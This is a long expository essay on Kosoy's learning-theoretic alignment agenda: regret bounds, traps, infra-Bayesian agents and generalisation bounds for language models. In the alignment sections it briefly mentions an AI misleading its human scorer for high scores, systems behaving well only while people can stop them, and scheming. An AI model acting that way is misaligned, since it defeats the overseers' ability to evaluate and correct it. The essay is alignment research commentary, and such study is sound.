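Kosoy's proposals for handling traps are research directions so far. In one, someone gives the agent a list of a few safe actions at the start. By trying those, the agent may discover more safe actions, and then others. Theorists would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only the safe actions it could have discovered this way. This seems a sensible standard, though someone has to supply a correct list. In another proposal, the agent can run computer programs and learn from their output before it acts. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so an agent that survived long enough could learn to plan better without risking much.

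### Passwords

Even without traps, theorists can't have the bound they would most like, which would guarantee that agents quickly learn environments with short descriptions. Such a bound might seem plausible because these environments contain little to learn.

In a hypothetical environment, an agent types zeros and ones into a terminal with a 20-bit password. After 20 digits, the terminal opens if the password is right and otherwise clears the entry so that the agent can try again. The agent earns one point per step for as long as it leaves the terminal open. The environment has a short description, made up of these rules and the 20 bits. It is also small, in the sense that an agent that knew the password could get from any state to any other in about 40 key presses. But there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible passwords, and an agent that tries them one by one needs about 524,000 attempts on average,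 or more than 10 million key presses. With a 40-bit password, it would need about 550 billion attempts.

Kosoy had considered a bound in which regret grows as a fixed power of the description's length, a fixed power of the travel time between states, and less than proportionally to T. The password game rules out such a bound. Lengthening the password from 20 bits to 40 adds only 20 bits to the description and doubles the travel time, but multiplies the number of attempts by about a million.

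Regret compares the agent with somebody who already has the password, but no algorithm can guess it faster, so it would be unfair to blame the agent. Kosoy therefore treats both traps and passwords as faults in how theorists define guarantees. The example also shows that a preference for simple hypotheses is not enough to make an environment learnable, which is one reason the frugal universal prior is so hard to find.

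### When every hypothesis is false

The remaining failure may lie in the agent's design. Take the original cart, which believes that either A or B is true, and add the forklift driver who always parks in the corridor that the cart used last. Suppose nothing else ever blocks the way. The cart updates its weights correctly after every trip:

| Trip | Weight on A before the trip | Corridor chosen | Result |
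| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | Left | Clear |
| 2 | 81% | Left | Blocked |
| 3 | 46% | Right | Clear |
| 4 | 32% | Right | Blocked |
| 5 | 70% | Left | Clear |

After four trips the weights return to their starting values, so the pattern repeats forever. The cart succeeds on half its trips, while a cart that alternated between corridors would succeed on all of them. More data will never help, because neither of the cart's hypotheses includes a driver who reacts to the cart.

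The designers could add this driver to the hypothesis class, but they can't add everything. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that an exact description of the physical world would have an astronomical number of states, and that working out its consequences would take far more computation than the agent has. Other agents add to the difficulty, because if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, the simulation never ends. Even AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, has this problem, because it considers only computable hypotheses and a world that contains another AIXI isn't computable.

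For plain prediction, theorists have a well-developed way to handle nonrealizability: they compare the learner with the hypothesis closest to the truth. Some have extended this to agents that act, but with an extra loss proportional to the distance between the closest hypothesis and the real environment. If that loss is 0.01 points a step, the agent may lose 10,000 points over a million steps, and learning will not reduce the figure. Appel and Kosoy also object that these results typically require a hypothesis that is roughly right everywhere, while realistic approximations tend to work in some regions and fail in others.

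### Beliefs that leave some things open

An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a hypothesis that describes part of the world and makes no claim about the rest. The hypothesis is a set of probability distributions (a closed, convex one, in the mathematics), and the agent does not assign probabilities to the distributions inside it. If K is the set and r(a) the reward from action a, the agent picks the action that maximises

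min over μ in K of E_μ[r(a)]

It finds each action's lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set, then takes the action for which that lowest value is highest.

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and the agent believes only that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. The worst case is 0.4, so the agent would pay up to $40. For a ticket that pays $100 on tails, the worst case is a 0.7 chance of heads, so the agent would pay up to $30. A Bayesian who settled on a 0.55 chance of heads would pay up to $55 for the heads ticket and $45 for the tails ticket.

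The Bayesian's two prices add up to $100, which is what the two tickets together are certain to pay. The infra-Bayesian's prices add up to only $70. But the infra-Bayesian will also pay up to $100 for the two tickets as a package, because the chance of heads that is worst for one ticket is best for the other. So it can value a package at more than the sum of what it would pay for each part separately.

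For the same reason, such an agent can gain by acting at random. Suppose it can take one of the tickets for free. The heads ticket has a worst-case value of $40 and the tails ticket $30. If the agent tosses its own fair coin to choose between them, its expected payoff is $50 whatever the chance of heads, as long as that chance does not depend on the agent's toss.

People often price bets in a similar way. Kosoy uses the example of the Ellsberg paradox, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet on the known urn more highly, whether the bet is on red or on black. A range of probabilities for red in the unknown urn, such as 0.4 to 0.6, can explain both preferences, but no single probability can.

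The cart could use a hypothesis like "the corridor I did not use last is clear at least 90% of the time" and leave everything else open. This is true of the warehouse with the forklift driver. Under this hypothesis, alternating corridors gives the best worst case, so a cart that acted on it would succeed without any model of the driver. The real world is still too large for the agent to describe completely, but a partial description can be true of it.

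Mathematically, the agent plays a game against an opponent who picks the worst distribution in the set. Kosoy calls this opponent Murphy and stresses in her thesis that he is only a way to represent caution about uncertainty that can't be quantified.

### What an infra-Bayesian regret bound covers

Appel and Kosoy define regret for agents of this kind as follows. A model M assigns to each action a set of probability distributions over what the agent may observe. M is true if the environment always stays inside these sets. Within them it may change from round to round and react to anything the agent has done. Let V_M be the best worst-case reward per round under M, which is the reward from the action that the previous formula would pick. The agent's regret for M is

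Regret(M, T) = max over environments consistent with M of (T · V_M − E[r₁ + … + r_T])

Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a sure 45 cents and a ticket that pays one dollar on heads. If the chance of heads under M is between 0.4 and 0.7, the ticket is worth 40 cents in the worst case, so V_M is 45 cents. An agent with low regret will earn close to 45 cents a round or more. This holds even if somebody studies the agent and swaps the coin before every toss, as long as each coin's chance of heads stays within that range.

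If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, an agent that always takes the sure money still has no regret for M, even though it gives up an average of 25 cents a round, or $250,000 over a million rounds. If the environment can leave the range, M is false and the bound for M no longer applies. Infra-Bayesianism weakens the assumption that the truth is in the hypothesis class, but some model in the class still has to be true.

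A stricter definition would compare the agent with the best single action in hindsight, as theorists often do when an opponent picks the rewards. But when tasks have many steps, this regret must grow exponentially with the length of the task in some environments. Appel and Kosoy chose the weaker comparison to avoid this result.

### What Kosoy and Appel have proved

The first bound came from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In one of its examples, an algorithm sets the traffic lights at two junctions. The residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed but unknown number of trips on an average day, some to the beach and some to the cinema. The split can change from day to day for any reason, including how the lights are set. Kosoy proved that the algorithm's regret, compared with the best fixed setting of the lights under the worst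 split of trips, grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

The algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that still fit the data. It acts on the one with the highest worst-case reward, so it is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst outcome that hypothesis allows. It repeats the same action until the results let it shorten the list substantially.

The proof depends on four assumptions:

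- A hypothesis may restrict only the expected value of the outcome.
- It must do this with equations, so inequalities are not allowed.
- The reward must be a convex function of the outcome, and cannot change faster than the outcome does.
- A vector with a limited number of dimensions must be enough to label every hypothesis.

The rule about equations is restrictive even for a single coin toss. An equation either fixes the chance of heads exactly or leaves it entirely open, so the theorem does not directly cover a range such as 0.4 to 0.7. Kosoy had good reason to impose the rule, because she showed that for one natural family of problems with inequalities in D dimensions, regret must grow at least as fast as T^((D − 3)/(D − 1)). That bound is √T in five dimensions but T^0.98 in 101 dimensions, which is barely better than not learning at all.

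Appel and Kosoy drop the restriction to equations and ask more generally how an agent should trade reward against information. Sometimes an agent's actions produce much the same observations under several models, so it can't tell which is true. It should then choose actions that do fairly well under all of them. A number called the decision-estimation coefficient measures how much it might still lose. Researchers had already worked out the theory for ordinary probabilities, and Appel and Kosoy extended it to sets of probabilities. If the coefficient falls in proportion to the remaining error in the agent's beliefs, and the agent can estimate well enough, regret can grow as slowly as √T.

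The estimates come from an imaginary prediction market. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the market's predictions keep straying from it. One extra bettor profits if the market keeps overestimating the agent's reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, so none of them can keep winning forever. The market's predictions therefore can't stay badly wrong, or keep overestimating the reward, for long.

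Appel and Kosoy also applied the theory to tasks that the agent repeats many times. For T attempts at a task with H steps, S possible states and A possible actions, they obtained a regret of about

H · √(S³ · A · T)

An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). At T = 1,000,000 attempts, the part that depends on T is 1,000 in the new bound, compared with 10,000 in the earlier one. The new bound has a worse dependence on the number of states, so it is an improvement only when T is large.

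Two features of this result limit its use in the real world. Every attempt begins from the same starting state, so a trap can ruin at most one attempt. The number of states also becomes enormous in any detailed description. For example, twenty objects with ten possible conditions each have 10²⁰ joint states. Appel and Kosoy did not find an efficient algorithm, and it is an open question whether any algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can achieve √T here. Kosoy's thesis also does not consider computing time.

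In *Ambiguous Online Learning* the learner predicts and does not act. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of predicting a car's motion without assuming anything about the driver. The laws of physics allow several next positions, so the learner answers with a set of them. If h(x) is the set that the true hypothesis allows in situation x, α the learner's answer and y what actually happens, the answer is correct when

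y ∈ α ⊆ h(x)

The learner is overconfident if its prediction leaves out what actually happens, and underconfident if its prediction includes something that the true hypothesis rules out. If only overconfidence counted as an error, the learner could always be right by predicting that anything might happen.

Kosoy proved that only three outcomes are possible, again apart from logarithmic factors. Depending on the hypothesis class, the best learner's mistakes over T rounds stay below a constant, grow like √T, or can occur in every round. In the √T case, it would make roughly 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. The corresponding theory for single answers has only the first and last cases. The proof assumes a finite list of possible answers and a true hypothesis inside the class. The learner can cope with a driver it knows nothing about, but it still needs the right physics among its hypotheses. Kosoy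 reports that early attempts to remove this assumption ran into trouble because the classical methods do not seem to work.

*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) brings computing time into the theorems. It presents fast algorithms that need little memory to predict highly repetitive sequences. The number of mistakes they make depends on how compactly one can generate the sequence. One measure of this is the length of the shortest list of instructions that builds the sequence by joining earlier pieces together. For instance, one can write "ab" about a million times by starting with "ab" and doubling the result 20 times. The other measure is the number of internal states in the smallest machine that can read a position in the sequence, digit by digit, and return the symbol there. Two states are enough for a sequence that records whether the binary form of each position has an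 odd number of ones, even though that sequence never settles into a repeating cycle.

*Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) adds related measures of complexity, and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) studies a tradeoff between efficiency and the range of sequences that a method can describe. The agenda needs fast learning in a rich class of hypotheses, so this is the right problem to work on. But sequence prediction is still a long way from an agent, because the sequences do not respond to the predictor and there are no rewards to collect or traps to fall into. The two works on agents that do act do not show that their algorithms are fast.

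### Whether worst-case choice is too cautious

An agent that prepares for the worst might never do anything useful. A delivery cart that planned for every conceivable disaster, for example, would stay in its garage. If its beliefs allowed anything to happen, every action would have the same worst case.

The reply is that each hypothesis limits what the imaginary opponent may do. Appel and Kosoy add that several of an agent's hypotheses can be true at once, some much more specific than others. In the coin game, "the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7" and "the chance of heads is 0.7" may both be true. An agent with low regret for every hypothesis in its class has to do about as well as the most favourable true one allows. If the second hypothesis is true, the ticket is worth 70 cents, so the agent can't keep taking the sure 45 cents for ever. When the environment is friendly in a way that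 the agent's hypotheses can describe, the agent will learn to take advantage of it.

This answers the simplest form of the objection. The agent's caution depends on its hypothesis class, and if the class contains only the wide range, the agent may pass up the better option indefinitely. Adding specific models requires little extra data, since the error term in the prediction market grows only with the logarithm of their number. But the market needs a bettor for each model, so adding them could take a lot of computing time. The reply also concerns long-run averages, and an agent may be far too cautious for a long time before the average improves.

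### How many problems the framework solves

*A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, an essay from February 2023, argued that the framework solves fewer problems than its supporters claim. At the time, supporters had few regret bounds to cite in reply. Two months later, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still listed the bandit thesis as forthcoming. Most of its other infra-Bayesian results concerned the mathematics of the beliefs themselves, including a rule for updating them that keeps an agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans.

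The bounds published since then weaken the criticism about nonrealizability, but its other points still seem right. None of these bounds deals with permanent traps, no definition of regret makes a password easier to guess, and the framework does not by itself make learning fast.

Kosoy's restatement lists infra-Bayesianism alongside two other approaches to nonrealizability, the case where no hypothesis in the learner's class is true. One is comparison with the closest hypothesis, which she can rewrite in infra-Bayesian terms. The other relies on a preference for simple hypotheses. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that a version of the Solomonoff prior learns to predict the computable part of a sequence even when the rest is not computable. So critics can reasonably say that infra-Bayesianism is not the only way to handle nonrealizability.

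She does claim two results that she can't see how to get from the alternatives. One is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that do not place themselves at the centre of the universe. The other is a way to represent environments that react to what an agent is going to do, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor decides whether to put money in a box by forecasting the agent's choice. These results let theorists formalize more situations, but they are less help in showing how well an agent would perform in them.

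### From low regret to alignment

All the regret bounds above take the reward as given. In Appel and Kosoy's theorems, it is a known function of the agent's action and observation. A regret bound is therefore a guarantee about alignment only if the reward measures what the user cares about. The warehouse cart's reward, for example, ignores the people in the corridors, so they may be worse off with a low-regret cart than with one that learned nothing.

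Much of what people care about never appears in an agent's observations. Suppose a health ministry wants fewer malaria cases, and its AI sees only official reports. A natural fix is for the AI to score each report by the expected number of real cases behind it. If a report lists 100 cases and is equally likely to be accurate or falsified to hide a true figure of 10,000, the AI counts it as 5,050 cases.

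*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives several reasons why this repair is not enough. The ministry wants a guarantee about the world it lives in, but the calculation averages over two possible worlds, neither of which has 5,050 cases. Proofs of low regret also need the goal to have a fairly regular form, which may be a natural assumption when the goal is stated in terms of patients but an unnatural one once it is translated into reports. And because two agents with different sensors have different observations, there is no obvious way to say that they want the same thing. Kosoy therefore wants a theory in which the goal can refer to the world directly.

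Somebody also has to supply the goal. Programmers can write a reward for clear corridors, but nobody has managed to write one for human values. A person could watch the AI and score its behaviour, but then low regret means getting high scores, and misleading the person may be an efficient way to get them. Kosoy proposes that the AI infer the goal from its user. A regret bound would then have to cover a goal that the agent does not know at the start, and theorists would also have to prove that the user's behaviour contains enough information for the agent to learn the goal in a practical amount of time.

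## Applying the theory to neural networks

Even if theorists had a regret bound that allowed for traps, came with a fast algorithm and covered a goal learned from a user, it would apply only to an algorithm with a stated prior and hypothesis class. Nobody has written down either one for a trained network; engineers have only the parameters that gradient descent produced.

To carry the theorem over to the network, researchers would need three things:

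- a description of what gradient descent learns from a given architecture and data set
- a link from that description to some prior, so that the terms in the theorem refer to something real in the network
- a way to check the theorem's assumptions on the network that a company has actually trained

### What a network can express and what it can learn

What a network learns depends on which functions gradient descent can reach, and that depends on how the error varies across all possible parameter settings for a particular data set. Kosoy warned Petillo that it is therefore not enough to list the functions the network could compute with the right parameters.

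A parity problem illustrates the difference between what a network can compute and what gradient descent can find. Suppose we secretly choose 30 of the positions in a 60-bit string, out of about 10¹⁷ possible choices. The label of a string is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A network with a single layer of about 30 ReLU units can compute this label perfectly. But gradient descent depends on small improvements, and here a nearly correct guess does no better than chance. A guess with 29 of the positions right and one wrong gives the true label on exactly half of all strings.

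In this case, ordinary algebra can instead recover the positions from about a hundred examples. But if a small share of the labels are flipped at random, no known method stays fast as the strings get longer.

Cryptography gives a more general result. A network can compute any function that a small logic circuit can, including a cipher with a secret key built in. An efficient algorithm that learned to predict the cipher's output from examples would break the cipher. So if secure ciphers exist, networks can express some functions exactly that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

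In the interview, Kosoy pointed to theorems of this kind and inferred that real data must have some property that makes it easier to learn than a cipher, since networks do learn many real tasks. The same methods work on text, sound and images, so she expects the property to be very general and to have a simple mathematical description. She guesses that the world consists of parts, and that events on different scales of space or time are largely separate, as when an engineer can design a bridge without keeping track of its atoms.

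Deep-learning theorists have reached a similar view. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no single learning strategy can generalise on arbitrary data. It then lists regularities that many data sets share. For example, word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and so do the spectra of many images and sounds. It also describes image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests that much of the result comes from something the systems have in common.

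The inference seems right, but it is only an argument that some helpful structure exists. Nobody has shown that power laws or separate scales are enough for gradient descent to succeed. The structure also can't be present everywhere, because the world contains ciphers, and people and machines that try to be hard to predict.

### The frugal universal prior

Kosoy wants to capture this structure in what she calls a frugal universal prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists the properties it should have:

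1. It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.
2. It is rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows only as a fixed power of the length of the description and of the agent's history.
4. If there are no traps, an agent can also learn which hypothesis is true in a reasonable time, with a good regret bound.

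AIXI's prior has the first two properties but lacks the others, while the priors that come with fast algorithms are usually too poor to have the first two. Limiting the running time of AIXI's programs doesn't work well either. Kosoy suggests this may be because such a limit is unrelated to how a program is built from parts.

Kosoy would prefer a language in which every hypothesis is built from manageable pieces. For example, if twenty objects with ten conditions each never affect one another, an agent can plan for each separately and consider only 200 states instead of 10²⁰. One candidate language, compositional polytope-MDPs, has two operations. One puts independent processes side by side, and the other arranges processes in a hierarchy of time scales. An agent can compute the best policy for anything written in this language in a reasonable time, so it has the third property. But in 2023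 Kosoy still listed regret bounds for it as future work, and two operations can't describe much of a world in which objects constantly interact. Her other candidates were also unfinished.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also suggests that theorists might find the frugal universal prior faster by studying neural networks. Kosoy thinks it plausible that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are already learning algorithms for this prior. If so, theorems about it would connect immediately to real systems.

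This is an attractive idea, but Kosoy offers no test of it. The success of language models is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because it mainly concerns prediction, while the third and fourth properties concern planning and reward. A network could predict the world very well without being close to the best policy for acting in it.

Kosoy nevertheless doesn't prioritize deep-learning theory. She argues that many academics already work on it, and that a breakthrough could help people build more powerful AI. She told Petillo that today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to human-level AI, and that she wants her theory to cover humans as well.

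The first reason is a sensible way to divide the work, but her route to existing systems then depends on a project run by other people, who are mostly not thinking about agents. The worry about capabilities is harder to judge. According to Simon and colleagues, theory plays little role in everyday deep-learning practice. Companies have evidently been able to build stronger systems without it, though a theoretical breakthrough could still change that.

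### Why a general bound can be empty

Learning theorists already have theorems that apply to trained networks. A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's error rates on its training examples and on new examples from the same source. One of the simplest bounds depends on the length of the model's description.

Suppose somebody picks a model before seeing any data and then tries it on n independent examples. The chance that the observed error rate is too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). A trained model is different, because the training procedure chose it to fit the examples. The bound therefore has to hold for every model that training might have produced. To arrange this, theorists choose a total failure probability δ and allow each model with a k-bit description a share of δ · 2^(−k). (The shares add up to no more than δ, provided that no description is the beginning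 of another.) Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to this share and solving for ε gives

gap ≤ √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The factor 2^(−k) is the weight of a k-bit program under the Solomonoff prior, so this is a small example of a prior being useful in a theorem about a trained model.

With one million independent examples and δ = 0.05, the bound depends enormously on k:

| Model | Description length | Bound on the gap |
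| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each | 128 billion bits | About 210 |
| A model compressed to a much shorter description | 100,000 bits | About 0.19 |
| A model chosen before anyone saw the data | 0 bits | About 0.001 |

An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1, and the first bound is true but uninformative, or "vacuous". With a million examples, the bound becomes vacuous at about 2.9 million bits, enough for only 180,000 parameters of 16 bits each. Lowering the large model's bound to 0.19 without compressing the model would require about 1.28 trillion independent examples. Language models train on trillions of words, but neighbouring words in a document are far from independent.

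The large model may still generalise well despite its bound of 210, because the formula has to cover every model with a description that long, including one that has only memorised its training data. Real networks can do this. In a well-known experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on random labels, and the networks fitted them. A guarantee based only on the size of the network must therefore allow for total failure on new data. A short description rules out this kind of memorisation, since nobody can compress a million random labels into 100,000 bits.

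### The best bounds for language models

Researchers have now obtained informative bounds for some language models, mostly by making the description very short. The most impressive result is in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026). The paper studies a common kind of training that rewards a model whenever a program confirms that its answer is correct.

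They began with Qwen3.5-4B, an existing model with about four billion parameters, and trained a version of it in the usual way. They then used this version as the teacher for a second copy, the student, which could differ from the original model only through a small set of adjustable numbers. Finally, they rounded each of those numbers to one of five levels. The bound depends only on the finished student, not on how they found it, so they could use a large teacher without making the bound worse.

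On average, the student's changes were 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84–97% of the performance of standard training. Zhu and colleagues obtained lower bounds on the student's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, each valid with 95% confidence. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy.

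This is strong evidence that such bounds need not be vacuous for models of useful size. But the description covers only the changes to the original model, whose billions of parameters the theorem takes as given. In three of the four areas, the part of the penalty that reflects description length and the number of questions was 7–8%, with roughly 440,000 to 500,000 training questions. By the simpler formula above, this corresponds to about one kilobyte of changes.

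The proof also assumes that the training questions are independent of the original model. This is difficult to check when the developer may have trained that model on much of the public web, possibly including the same questions. The guarantee holds only for new questions from the same source. Nobody has shown that the method can compress the training of much larger models without a serious loss of accuracy.

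Other recent bounds are looser or cover less:

- *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) concerns choosing a prompt for a model and leaves its parameters alone. A prompt is short, but 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 still take about 1,660 bits, and with 1,000 examples the formula gives a gap of 0.76. A prior that favours sensible prompts can shorten the effective description and improve the bound.
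- *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the internal features it uses. For Gemma-2B, the bound on the average loss per token was 13.6 bits, compared with 18.0 for random guessing. This is like narrowing about 256,000 possible tokens to 12,000, while the model's observed loss of 6.4 bits is like narrowing them to 86. For the older GPT-2 Small, the bound was informative with 200,000 calibration examples and vacuous with 32,000.

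Another problem with compression is that the theorem may cover only the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that an earlier bound for LLaMA2 applied to a version with two-bit parameters and may not hold for the original. A company that proved a theorem about a compressed copy and then released the full model would have no guarantee about the model its customers used.

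A company can also get this type of guarantee much more simply, by testing the model on 5,000 fresh questions that played no part in training. The description length then drops out of the formula, and the gap is at most 0.017 with 95% confidence. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for labelled questions from a different source. Bounds based on training data are therefore useful mainly because they help explain why learning works. A good test takes less work and is more precise for certifying a model on a known type of question.

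Neither method addresses Kosoy's worry about systems that behave well only while people can stop them, because neither the training data nor the test includes a situation where people can't. A system with a low average error can also still fail disastrously in rare cases.

### Where the theory of deep learning stands

In the early 2020s, Kosoy predicted that people would more likely than not have a pretty good theory of deep learning within a decade. She thought theorists had made considerable progress and the problem did not look intractable. That decade is not over, and the evidence so far is mixed.

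*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a paper by 14 theorists, is similarly optimistic. It argues that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, comparable to the mechanics of physics. But it also says that current understanding "remains primitive" and that, if anything, the mysteries have deepened in the era of large language models. According to the paper, researchers still need to explain how training comes to favour simple functions that generalise well. That explanation is the first of the three things a theorem about agents would need.

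Their best examples are partial. When gradient descent uses the whole data set at every step, researchers can now describe the path of training quite accurately as a smooth descent with a penalty on sharply curved regions of the error surface. Developers of large models use small random batches and more complicated update rules, and nobody has fully extended the description to these methods. *Quick Paper Review* (2026), a forum discussion of the survey, notes that most of the exactly solvable cases are linear networks or linearised versions of ordinary ones, with some recent progress on small non-linear networks.

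Theorists have worked out how to rescale a neural network so that the best learning rate (the size of each training step) stays nearly constant as the network gets wider. Without this rescaling, the best rate normally changes with width, and finding it again by trial and error on a huge model is expensive. With it, engineers can tune a small model and use the same rate on a large one. This supports Kosoy's claim that theory can help people extrapolate from small systems to large ones, although the result concerns efficient training and doesn't predict how the large model will behave.

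In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026), a sceptic partly retracts earlier criticism and credits this line of work with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions. The sceptic still regards the random-label experiment and a later result as very damaging to the older approach based on generalisation bounds.

If Kosoy's "pretty good theory" means one that helps engineers train networks, her forecast could well come true. A theory that could support theorems about agents is further away, and the field may not be working directly towards it. According to Simon and colleagues, the emerging theory favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds, whereas Kosoy's theorems are mostly about the worst case. An accurate theory of average behaviour might still provide the strong conjectures that she said would suffice in place of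 proofs, but someone would have to show that it also accounts for rare behaviour.

AISI asks researchers to work on both sides of this gap. It wants deep-learning theory that can forecast during training when a model is likely to start scheming, or which learning-rate schedule will push it towards harmful behaviour. It also asks whether anyone can derive a mathematical limit on how fast a model forgets its safety training as developers continue to train it.

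AISI wants the theory of agents to provide guarantees for agents that can run on the largest computers now in use, not just for idealised ones. It asks for a computable prior that favours simplicity, and cites Kosoy's candidate languages as possible starting points. It also wants a learning algorithm whose average loss shrinks even when the world contains traps and no hypothesis is exactly true, with password games as the standard test. AISI lists these among questions on which it knows of no earlier work, so it evidently does not think existing theory can already answer them.

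### Whether a trained network is an agent

A more basic objection is that the theory describes the wrong kind of object. A chatbot has no explicit list of hypotheses. Its developers may have used a reward in training, but the finished model isn't necessarily trying to obtain it. On this view, even a perfect theory of agents might have little to do with language models.

Kosoy's definition of an agent is deliberately broad, since it requires learning and planning but no particular algorithm. The objection is therefore less persuasive for systems trained to carry out long tasks, such as those that attacked Hugging Face, than for a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

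But a broad definition is useful only if people can tell which systems it fits and what goals those systems have. This is difficult because, for any behaviour, there is a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. By that standard, a stone lying in a field is a perfect agent whose goal is to lie there. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that nobody can infer a system's goals from its behaviour alone. Kosoy disagrees and thinks a suitable theory could make it possible.

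A measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter scores a system by how much reward it would collect across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. The score depends heavily on the programming language used to define "simple", and it assumes that the system receives the reward as one of its observations. The measure would not help a researcher find out what a trained network is aiming for.

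The objection is right about the current theory. A theorem that begins "let the agent have utility function U" has no definite meaning for a trained network until someone links the theory to such networks. But the objection doesn't rule out the theory applying later, since finding that link is one of the agenda's own five key problems.

### Reasoning by analogy

Kosoy's fallback is to reason by analogy, as engineers did when they based deep Q-learning on plain Q-learning. Q-learning is a method for learning how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. The algorithm keeps these estimates in a table. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it changes one entry:

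Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here α is the size of the step, γ makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. In 1992 Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct values. Their proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are bounded, that every action is tried infinitely often in every state, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

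Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network because a video game has too many states to list. The proof no longer applies, since changing the network to improve one estimate also changes others.

An example with two states shows how badly this can go. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. There is never any reward, so the correct value of both states is zero. Estimates stored in a table would shrink to zero. A "network" with a single parameter w, which estimates the two values as w and 2w, can also represent the correct answer, w = 0. But with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, an update in state 1 multiplies w by 1.08 and an update in state 2 multiplies it by 0.96. After 100 updates in each state, w is about 37 times its starting value and still growing.

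In practice, engineers found ways to keep deep Q-learning fairly stable, such as calculating the target from an older copy of the network, and it learned to play many Atari games well. The analogy was valuable because the simple theory gave engineers the update rule and a reason to try it. It also helped them look for problems, because they knew which of its assumptions the larger system broke.

For alignment, an analogy could justify choosing one design over another and running particular tests on it, but it could not justify confidence that the practical system is aligned. When deep Q-learning fails, the score is usually poor, so engineers can see that something is wrong. A misaligned system might score well until the failure mattered. Of the three routes Kosoy described, this one needs the least mathematics but relies most on the kind of testing she distrusts.

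### Experiments with infra-Bayesian learners

Researchers have recently begun to turn infra-Bayesianism into working programs. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent. The agent stores its beliefs as a short list of possibilities and chooses the policy with the best worst case.

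The agent first faced ordinary choices between two options with fixed chances of reward. When its list of possibilities had only one item, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

In the next environment, the chance of reward could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first option and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always took the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents used for comparison were each certain of one extreme case, and some of them chose the first option. This is a weak baseline because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian that spread its belief evenly over the ranges would also have chosen the second option.

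They also tested a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and either nothing or $10 in the closed one. Taking only the closed box is the better policy when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched policies at that threshold. However, the researchers had given the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

In the most informative experiment, agents again chose between two options, one that gave a point 70% of the time and another that did so 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the 70% option also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while each Bayesian agent began with a fixed estimate of that probability. Greedy agents took the action that looked best, while agents using Thompson sampling picked a hypothesis at random according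 to its current weight and acted as if it were true.

| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Initial weight on "risky" | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
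| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong estimate, but no better than a greedy one with the right estimate. In the mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. These numbers are consistent with runs of 100 choices in which the dangerous option has a 1% chance of catastrophe each time. If so, the infra-Bayesian agent in a safe world took the worse option 99 times out of 100, so excessive caution hurt its performance even in a very simple environment.

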